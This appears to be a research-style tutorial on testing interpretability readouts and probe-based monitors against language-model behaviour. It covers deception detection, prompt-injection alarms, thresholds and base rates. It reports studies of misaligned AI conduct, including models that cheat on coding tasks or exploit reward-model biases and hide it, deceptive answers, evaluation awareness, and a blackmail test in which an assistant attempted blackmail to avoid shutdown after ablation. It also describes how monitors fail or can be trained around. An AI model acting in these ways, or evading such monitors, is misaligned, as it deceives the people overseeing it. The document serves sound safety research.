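The study shows a large gap between what a probe can decode and how the model answers a yes-or-no question. It leaves open whether the model uses the probe's direction, because the projection came too late in the network and the swap was too weak.

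### When the intervention itself misleads

#### Hidden states outside the normal range

An intervention can produce a hidden state that the model would never compute, and the later layers may respond unpredictably. On commonsense questions, the coordinate in Ding and Zhang's study averaged 26.25 with a standard deviation of 3.79. Projecting out the direction set the coordinate to zero, almost seven standard deviations below its average. They argue that leaving the normal range cannot explain the effect, because removing other single directions did not have a similar effect. But removing one direction can move a state much further than removing another.

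Mean and resampling ablation reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. Resampling inserts values from real texts, but the combination of an inserted value and the rest of the state may be new, such as a strong "ant" component in a state that otherwise represents a web. Researchers can check whether the changed states have unusually large norms or are far from ordinary states, and whether the model still writes fluently.

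#### Backup pathways

Removing a direction may have no effect because the model has another copy of the information. Suppose the model outputs "eight" if either of two entries indicates a spider. Although the model uses both entries, its answer changes only if we remove both.

A later layer can also restore what a researcher removed earlier. In the Anthropic experiment, the remainder of the concept probes had much of its effect by causing later layers to write the concept into the lens's directions. It is therefore safer to remove a direction across a range of layers, then train a new probe on a later layer to check that the property is gone. Steering and exchanges are less vulnerable to backups because they add evidence for a new answer as well as removing evidence for the old one. But an exchange can still fail if a backup supports the original answer.

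#### Dormant routes

Patching can also give a positive result for a direction that the model doesn't normally use. Subspace patching copies only the part of a hidden state along chosen directions from one run to another:

h′ = h + ((h_donor − h)·v) v

Suppose the first entry of a hidden state is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants but has no effect on later layers. The second entry is always 0, though changing it would affect the answer. We patch from a spider prompt, (1, 0), into an ant prompt, (−1, 0), along v = (0.71, 0.71). The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its component along v is (1, 1), so the patched state is (0, 1). The answer changes because the patch uses a difference in the first entry, which has no effect, to change the second entry, which normally carries no information.

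*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and reports that it also affects subspaces with more than one dimension. The illusion is a particular concern for distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its directions from the results of patching. DAS trains a set of perpendicular directions so that swapping the activations along them between two runs gives the output that a hypothesis predicts (*MIB*, 2025). Training that rewards the right output can find a dormant route as easily as the route the model normally uses.

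In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

Even if Wu and colleagues are right that finding a dormant component isn't enough to reject an explanation, the arithmetic above shows that a successful patch isn't enough to accept one. One useful check is to patch the whole hidden state as well. In the example, this gives (1, 0), which leaves the answer unchanged. A partial patch that works better than the full one is a warning sign. Another check is to split the direction into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then test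 whether the first part differs between the two prompts in ordinary runs.

The Jacobian lens is partly protected from this problem. Each of its directions is a row of W_U J. If moving along a direction u never changes any token's score, then W_U J u is zero, so u is perpendicular to every lens direction. In the example, the lens would read only the second entry, which is 0 on both prompts, so there would be nothing to exchange. The protection is only partial because a direction with a very weak effect can cause nearly the same problem as one with no effect.

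### What a null or positive result supports

A null result supports only the claim that one change, of one size and at certain layers, had no detectable effect on one output. The model may still use the concept. For example, the Anthropic team had Claude continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking each line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. But the model broke the line at about the right place, so it must have tracked the length in some other form. When the team asked for a line's length directly, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

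A null result is more informative if the same intervention has an effect elsewhere, as it did here for the direct question. The experiment also needs a sample large enough to detect an effect of the expected size, and a check that the intervention removed the property from later layers.

A positive result shows that changing the direction can change the output. A more specific change in the output supports a stronger conclusion. If an ablation only makes the output worse, it may have damaged the model generally. If an exchange gives the predicted answer across several questions, and does so more often than matched controls, that is good evidence that later layers treat the direction as representing that concept. To conclude that the model used the direction in the original run, a researcher also needs evidence that the direction's value varied with the concept without intervention. Even then,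 the result applies only to the prompts tested, and predicting behaviour on new inputs requires a separate test.

### Interventions without a probe

If a probe has learned the wrong boundary, an intervention that relies on it can push a hidden state in the wrong direction. Khorasani and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own output. Suppose that the model is about to continue "The key" with "is", and the researcher wants "are". Their method, HDMI, computes how the margin between the two scores depends on the hidden state and moves the state in the direction that increases it fastest:

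margin = score of "are" − score of "is"

h′ = h + α · (gradient of the margin with respect to h)

At the last layer, this gradient is the difference between the unembedding rows for "are" and "is". The objective needs to include "is" because a change that raises the score of "are" can raise the score of "is" even more.

An intervention can be scored on completeness and selectivity, using probes that play no part in the intervention. Completeness is how much probability a probe gives to the intended value, such as a plural subject. Selectivity is how little the intervention changes a property that should stay the same, such as the number of another noun in the sentence. If a probe's probabilities for that other property move from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the shift is 0.1 out of a possible 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.7, or about 0.86.

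On Wikipedia sentences with Llama 3 8B, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94 and a selectivity of 0.81. AlterRep, which pushes hidden states across a linear probe's boundary, had a completeness of 0.95 but a selectivity of 0.65. HDMI did not score highest on every task. Its scores also come from the last layer, where moving the hidden state towards "are" and away from "is" is almost certain to change the verb. The scores therefore show that HDMI can control the output, but not that the model had used the subject's number to choose the verb.

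The two measures are useful for any intervention, since a readout direction that changes many unrelated properties is poor evidence about one concept. The gradient could also help test a readout at earlier layers. If g is the gradient of the margin on a particular prompt, adding a small amount α of the readout's direction v should change the margin by about α(v·g). If v is nearly perpendicular to g, small changes along v will have little effect on the choice between those two words, even if the readout is accurate.

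## Testing a readout against the model's behaviour

An intervention can show that a direction affects the output on prompts a researcher chose, but a monitor has to predict what the model will do on inputs nobody has examined. For example, an AI agent reading web pages may come across planted instructions, known as a prompt injection. A useful readout would raise an alarm before the agent obeys them.

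### Fixing the test in advance

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested such monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of an agent's tools. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B. The test followed an order that suits any readout:

1. Define the behaviour so that someone can score it without the readout. Gao's label was whether the agent went on to carry out the planted instruction.
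2. Fix the layer and position. Gao's main probe read layer 14 at the last token of the prompt, after the planted text and before the agent acted.
3. Set the threshold on tasks that appear in neither the training set nor the test set.
4. Score the test tasks once, and keep failed runs in the record. Gao planned 1,190 runs, of which 25 did not finish.
5. Compare the readout with a classifier that sees only the text available at the same moment.

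The probe did only slightly better than the text classifier, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.79. At thresholds meant to allow 5% false alarms, each detected 2 of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. On a dataset of prompts about high-stakes situations, by contrast, adding a probe to a text classifier raised detection from 38% to 64%. But that classifier used only the words, while the AgentDojo one also used forecasts from a larger language model, so the different baselines may explain part of the gap between the two results.

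Defining the behaviour is the hardest step in testing a readout for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be giving a learned response. A model told to play a liar may be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, so that it believes its own false statement.

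Researchers can check whether a response is correctly labelled as deceptive by varying the situation. If the model lies to mislead someone, its behaviour should depend on what that person already knows. Few datasets include such tests, so a high score usually shows that a probe detects the behaviour the dataset's builders constructed, which may have little in common, inside the model, with strategic deception.

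### What the model's confidence already reveals

A monitor can also use the model's output probabilities, with almost no extra computation. A readout that predicts errors is therefore useful only if it catches errors that can't be identified from low confidence. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for confidence.

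The behaviour to predict was the model's error on each token of Wikipedia text, measured by the surprisal of the true next token. Carmichael first fitted a regression that predicted this error from the highest probability in the model's output and the length of the hidden state. A linear probe on a middle layer then learned to predict whether the error was larger or smaller than the regression expected. The final measure was a partial correlation between the probe's score and the error. With a single control, its formula is

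partial correlation = (r_pe − r_pc · r_ec) / √((1 − r_pc²)(1 − r_ec²))

where p is the probe's score, e is the error and c is the control. Suppose that the probe's score and the error have a correlation of 0.5, and that each has a correlation of 0.7 with low confidence. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.02, so nearly all of the probe's apparent success comes from confidence.

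The two controls reduced the rank correlation in GPT-2 small from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60% of the signal on average, with a range of 44% to 76%. Carmichael then added a stricter control, a small neural network trained to predict the error from the final hidden state, which left a correlation of 0.140 in GPT-2 small. The middle layer therefore held some information about errors that this network did not recover from the final layer. Making the network up to eight times wider did not change the corresponding result in Qwen 2.5 7B.

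How much signal remains depends on the model's training. Carmichael followed two Pythia models that had the same data and hidden states of the same size:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, early in training | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| Partial correlation, end of training | 0.246 | 0.106 |
| The same at the end, also controlling for the final-layer predictor | 0.120 | 0.003 |
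| Perplexity at the end | 20.6 | 18.4 |

The larger model became better at predicting text while losing almost all of the readable signal about its own errors. Using nonlinear probes or probing other layers did not recover the signal. Carmichael emphasises architecture, because all three Pythia runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads ended near 0.10, while six other designs ended between 0.21 and 0.38. But Mistral 7B scored 0.313 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093, even though they have the same number of layers and heads and the same hidden state size. Since Pythia 1.4B had the signal early on and then lost it, it is safer to conclude that training determines what stays readable and that architecture can influence the outcome. A probe that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

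The practical benefit was small even where the signal survived. Carmichael let the probe and the confidence measure each flag 10% of tokens, and counted a token as an error if its surprisal was above the median. In GPT-2 small, the errors that the probe flagged and the confidence measure missed made up 10.8% of all errors. Random flags in place of the probe would have given 8.1%, because two unrelated selections of 10% of tokens overlap little. When each method flagged 20% of tokens, the probe's advantage over random flags fell from 2.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

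Without that random baseline, such counts show very little. Llama 3.1 8B had almost no signal beyond confidence, yet the errors that only its probe caught made up 9.7% of all errors, compared with 9.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B, which had a clear signal. Carmichael also reports that on question-answering tasks, with 20% flagged, only the probe caught about one in eight errors. That result has no random baseline, and the figure for random flags in the GPT-2 test was 13%.

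### Behaviour known by construction

Researchers can also build the behaviour into a model, so that they know what a readout should find. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* includes a simple case. Its lens showed no sign of disbelief in models trained to accept facts in the prompt. But when the original model, without this training, read text that treated a false fact as true, words about falsity appeared in the lens's output well above their usual level. The lens can therefore detect disbelief in at least one model, which makes its failure to find any in the trained models more informative.

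#### A marker for unspoken evaluation awareness

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which can change how they behave. Researchers usually measure this recognition by looking for remarks about it in the model's written reasoning, but this misses cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) provides a label for those cases.

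The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about evaluation from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from hidden states, using readouts built on the original model, for which § had no such meaning.

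They first checked what the sign tracks. When the system prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94%. Telling it that it was not being evaluated cut the rate below 1% on every test set tried. The sign therefore responds to the idea of evaluation, but when the prompt doesn't mention evaluation, the model mostly recognises exam-like questions. Across prompts, the sign had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and −0.09 with its remarks about the tester's intentions.

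The researchers compared 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens, ten linear probes, and activation oracles, which are copies of the model trained to answer questions about a hidden state. The table gives the AUROC of the best readout of each kind at the header before the model's reply:

| Test set | Jacobian lens | Probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
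| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable on all four sets, and even these scores are optimistic. On BBH, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any readout in the table. The researchers also picked the best readouts and the best position by their scores on the same labels. Such a choice can matter a lot. In the oracle comparison, with the oracle's special training switched off, the median was 0.362 using the readout that was best for the oracle, but 0.580 using the best of 18 readouts for the untrained version.

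The readouts may still detect evaluation awareness in ordinary models, despite the low scores. Training may have moved the hidden states away from those the readouts were fitted to, or taught the model to produce the sign without using its usual representation of being tested. One probe direction had a median AUROC of only 0.485, but steering along it raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way cut it to 0.2%. The model can respond to that direction, even though the direction's value without steering was useless for predicting the sign on three of the four test sets.

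#### Audits with the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic team audited two models with known misbehaviour. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Its training began with documents describing such cheats, continued with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and ended with safety training that only partly removed the misbehaviour. The team gave the model from each stage 40 ordinary coding prompts and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" among the lens's top ten at the start of the reply.

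The lens readout of an untampered baseline contained almost none of these words. They were common after training on the documents alone, more common after reinforcement learning, and somewhat less common after safety training. The signal was strongest when the team forced the reply to begin with "I", and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote itself. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens detected no signal at any stage, which is consistent with misbehaviour limited to code.

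The other model had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score replies during training, and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly preferred it. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even on neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in the lens's readout of a baseline model, or in the logit lens's readout of the misbehaving one.

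These are good results for screening a model, but they don't show that the lens can be used to predict which replies will contain misbehaviour, because the words also appeared where the reply was harmless. The words might also reflect the subject of the training, since they appeared in the cheating model after it was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. A useful control would be a model trained on documents that discuss the same cheats but describe models that refuse to use them. The team also knew both traits when it chose the words to count, which an auditor of an unknown model would not.

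The Anthropic team does not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. Well-practised computations can bypass the representations it reads, as when Claude tracked the length of a line without any number appearing in the lens. Misbehaviour that training has reinforced often enough might bypass them too. A plan might also not show up clearly if its central concept has no single-token name. An alarm from the lens is therefore a reason to examine a transcript, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the transcript is safe.

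### When the inputs change

A readout's test score applies to inputs like those in the test. In 2025, for example, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a linear probe on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions. Carmichael's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe transferred to tests of strategic deception with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, but that it sometimes responded to the topic of deception when there was no intent to deceive.

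#### New topics and new kinds of lie

A test that changes only the topic is often easy to pass. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But on every topic, the lies came from prompts that proposed a game of fiction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt template.

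Probes have more difficulty when the kind of lie changes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. With that prompt, the user expects false statements, so the test separates whether a statement is true from whether the user expects it, which usually go together.

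A probe can rank nearly every case backwards. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, models answered truthfully when the user was an ally and falsely when the user was a rival. Probes fitted only on truthful conversations had an AUROC near zero on the false ones at the final layer, while probes fitted on a mixture of both reached 1.000. When a model always tells the truth, "this is true" and "this is what I will say" have identical labels. A probe that learned what the model will say would be exactly wrong once the model started lying. Refitting a probe can also change the result. On one version of the prompt, a refitted probe and a frozen one were both perfect on held-out truthful examples, but on the same rival conversations the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986.

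Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, conclude that organisations should match probes to particular kinds of deception. The choice of training prompt explained 71% of the variation in their probes' performance. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind of deception improved it by 0.108. They picked those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect. However, they also report synthetic tests in which knowing the kind of deception in advance was enough to choose the probe.

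#### Longer inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To create long test inputs, they hid harmful requests among whole code repositories. Ordinary inputs built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All but one of the probes in the table trained without long inputs:

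| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention with the highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A 100-token request contributes about 0.01% of an average taken over 900,000 tokens. Taking the maximum instead can easily raise a false alarm, because a single high score among the many harmless tokens is enough. Averaging within short windows and then taking the highest window average reduces both problems. Training on long inputs worked equally well but cost 22 times as much.

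The window probe was still vulnerable to other changes. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues' work informed probes that Google has deployed.

#### Other languages and the model's own words

A monitor may also have to work in several languages, and He and colleagues found that the words a lens returns depend on the language of the texts used to fit it. The builder can start by translating the test set, but a fluent speaker should check that translation hasn't changed whether each request is harmful. The builder should also report false alarms separately for each language, because an acceptable average can hide a language in which the monitor raises them constantly.

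Moving from replies written by others to the model's own is another kind of shift. People who write examples of deception tend to make it recognisable, and their replies may contain words that the model would never generate. The signal was weaker on the cheating model's own tokens, which is a reason not to rely on results from forced openings. A test for a monitor should therefore include replies that the model generated itself, labelled according to what the model went on to do.

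Training a model against a readout can also make the readout unreliable, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it while still producing the behaviour the readout is meant to detect.

### Base rates, thresholds and calibration

Test sets often contain similar numbers of positive and negative cases, but in use the behaviour may be rare. Suppose that it occurs in 1 case in 1,000, and that a monitor detects 95% of these cases with false alarms on 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 cases:

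- 100 have the behaviour, and the monitor detects 95 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and the monitor raises 999 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, or 8.7%. In general, if π is the share of cases with the behaviour, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half of the alarms to be right at the same detection rate, f would have to fall to about 0.1%.

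A stricter threshold does not always make a probe's alarms more reliable. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the work of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and used a probe to detect falsified results. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It detected 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If the behaviour occurred in 1 case in 1,000, about 2.8% of alarms would be correct at the 2% false-alarm rate and 1.9% at the 1% rate, because detection fell by two-thirds while false alarms fell by half. The study measured false alarms per turn and detection per trajectory, so the share of correct alarms would be lower at both settings for agents that take many turns.

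#### High AUROC with no detection

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that nobody would use. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 94 score below them all. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows only 5% false alarms detects nothing. One of Gao's AgentDojo probes had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual runs but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold.

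A probe with a higher AUROC can be a worse monitor. When Gao retrained a refusal-predicting probe to perform better at low false-alarm rates, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold meant for 10% false alarms, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at 5% failed, so this result illustrates the mismatch between AUROC and performance at a chosen threshold but is not evidence for the retraining method.

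#### How much data a threshold needs

A strict threshold requires many harmless examples. Suppose a builder sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold is α, the chance that none of the m cases exceeds it is (1 − α)^m. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α, the builder needs

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 cases for a 5% limit, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, roughly the limit the base-rate example called for. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases on a benchmark of web tasks, too few even for a 10% limit, and so set no threshold.

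The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble those used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 19% for the main probe and 20% for a combination of probe and text. Gao calculates that sampling error alone would produce a gap as large as the probe's only about 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks probably differed from those used to set the thresholds.

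False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent checks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per check, the chance is 40% after ten checks. The builder should therefore set the threshold for the unit that people will review, such as a whole task.

#### Choosing by cost, and reading a score as a probability

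If some errors are worse than others, the builder can choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. Leaving out the cybersecurity questions, a threshold with 0.5% false alarms and 20% misses has a weighted error of (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 20)/55 = 2.3%, and one with 2% false alarms and 10% misses has (50 × 2 + 5 × 10)/55 = 2.7%. The first threshold is better by this measure, even though it misses twice as many attacks.

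They also used two thresholds, so that the probe alone classified inputs with very high or very low scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the 8% in between. The combination had a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide. A second check is most valuable for rare behaviours. If another monitor in the base-rate example confirmed 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones, about 86 true and 50 false alarms would remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes.

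A score is calibrated if it can be read as a probability: about 80% of cases scored 0.8 are positive. Calibration depends on the base rate. A probe calibrated on equal numbers of positive and negative cases may give a score of 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. If the behaviour occurs in 1 case in 1,000, multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives a probability of 1.9%. This correction works only if the positive cases look like the positive cases used for calibration, and the negative cases like the negative ones. Otherwise the builder needs to label new cases from actual use, and can then group them by score and check how often the behaviour occurs in each group.

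### Sorting disagreements

When a readout and the behaviour disagree, the label may be wrong, the readout may be wrong, or the model may represent something it doesn't express. The label is the easiest to check, so it should come first.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, compared recognition of danger with behaviour in six models. They counted safety-related words in a Jacobian lens's top 100 tokens just before each reply. Recognition is the AUROC of this count for telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming. Separate software graded the replies to the harmful requests:

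| Model | Recognition | Replies graded harmful | Replies detected as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 5% | 71% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20% | 38% |

Prosvirnin and colleagues report that the model with extra safety training answered dangerous questions by calling the request illegal and then offering an alternative. The refusal detector looked for stock opening phrases and missed these replies, and the harm grader apparently mistook the long answers for harmful instructions. These labelling errors probably explain why the model seems to recognise danger and then help anyway. Having people grade a sample of the replies without seeing the lens scores would settle the question.

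Qwen3-1.7B is harder to classify. It might represent a request as dangerous and still comply, but the table can't establish this because both figures are averages over all requests. The lens could have found few safety-related words on the same 20% of requests that got harmful replies, in which case the readout and the behaviour would agree. Classifying the model requires comparing the lens result with the reply for each request.

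If the label appears correct, the builder can next test the readout by comparing it with a refit, a different kind of readout and a text-only classifier on the disputed cases. An alarm that disappears with a refit, or that also occurs on harmless texts about the same topic, is probably a readout error. The reversed truth probes are probably readout errors too, since probes fitted on a mixture of conversations recovered the truth from the same models.

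When a readout disagrees with the model's behaviour, the possibility that the model holds information it doesn't express should be the last explanation considered. It can be used to excuse any false alarm, so it needs positive evidence. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two states of the world, then forced its reply to begin with the option it liked less. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more than when the forced choice was the preferred option or a factual error. The model still went on to argue for the forced option in 88% of cases. The comparisons make a readout error less likely, but without an intervention it is unclear whether the representation affected what the model did.

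A blackmail test provides that kind of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, and it never did so in 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the scenario. After the directions for such words were ablated, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it described the scenario as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%. Its behaviour alone had given no sign of this tendency. The model still declined in most runs, usually on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

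Correcting labels only where the readout disagrees with them can also inflate the readout's score. Each correction turns an apparent mistake into a success, while wrong labels that match the readout stay in place. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of agreements, without knowing whether the readout and the label agree in any given case.
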